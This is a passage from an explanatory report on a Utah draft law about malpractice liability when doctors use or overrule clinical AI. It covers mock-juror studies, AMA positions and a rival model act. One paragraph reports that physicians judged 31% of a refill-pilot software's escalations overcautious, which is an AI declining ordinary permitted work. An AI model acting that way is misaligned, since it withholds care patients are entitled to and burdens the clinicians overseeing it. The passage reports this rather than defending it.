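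The AI's flag raised the share against the radiologist from 56.3% to 72.9%, and disclosing the error rate lowered it to 48.8%. If the researchers split the 652 people evenly among five versions of the case (in the other two, the AI agreed with the radiologist, with or without an error rate), each group had about 130. The rise of almost 17 points would then have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rise and the drop are both too large to be luck, but the gap between 56.3% and 48.8% could be.

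The other participants read about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond by ordering unnecessary scans.

In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 53% faulted that radiologist, compared with about 75% for one who read the scan only once, after seeing the flag.

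In all these cases the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, whereas the draft's presumption covers cases in which the AI is wrong and the doctor follows it. Earlier work comes closer to that situation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject the advice. So a doctor who follows the AI may already have an advantage with juries, and the presumption would add to it. A doctor who overrules the AI needs more help, but gets only the general rule that not using AI is not in itself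 a breach.

Refill pilots will produce cases of this kind. Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of the software's escalations were overcautious. Whenever a physician renews a drug that the AI declined to renew and the patient is harmed, a jury will hear that the AI had raised a warning. The physician would want the jury to hear the 31% figure too, which is one more reason for companies to publish their disagreement rates, as the Office expects them to.

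Mock jurors are an imperfect guide because they read a short text about radiology, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and argue with each other. Before the Legislature votes, the Office could ask for a test of whether an instruction like the draft's would shrink the 17-point effect.

### Status and reactions

The draft has no bill number. Its sponsors intend it for the legislative session that opens in January 2027. The Office calls the text "not set in stone" and invites comments. No doctors' group, hospital or pilot company appears to have published a response by early December 2026. Nonalgorithmic asked who in a health system would do all the reviewing.

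Positions taken before the draft suggest who may support or oppose it. In November the American Medical Association called for laws that shield physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, and that make AI companies carry insurance and disclose performance data. The draft's presumption would give physicians part of that shield. The association also wants hospitals to be responsible when they require the use of a faulty tool, whereas the draft would stop them from requiring it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also opposed indemnification clauses in an earlier framework. These clauses let a vendor pass the cost of a claim to its customer. The draft's rule on full recovery determines whom the patient can collect from, but it may not stop a vendor from using such a clause to get the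 money back from a hospital afterwards.

Companies may prefer the model law in the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which would license AI services as a type of provider and require insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. Both proposals would make a company responsible for its software's decisions, but the Cicero version would give it a lasting right to operate in return, while Utah's draft offers at most three years in the sandbox.
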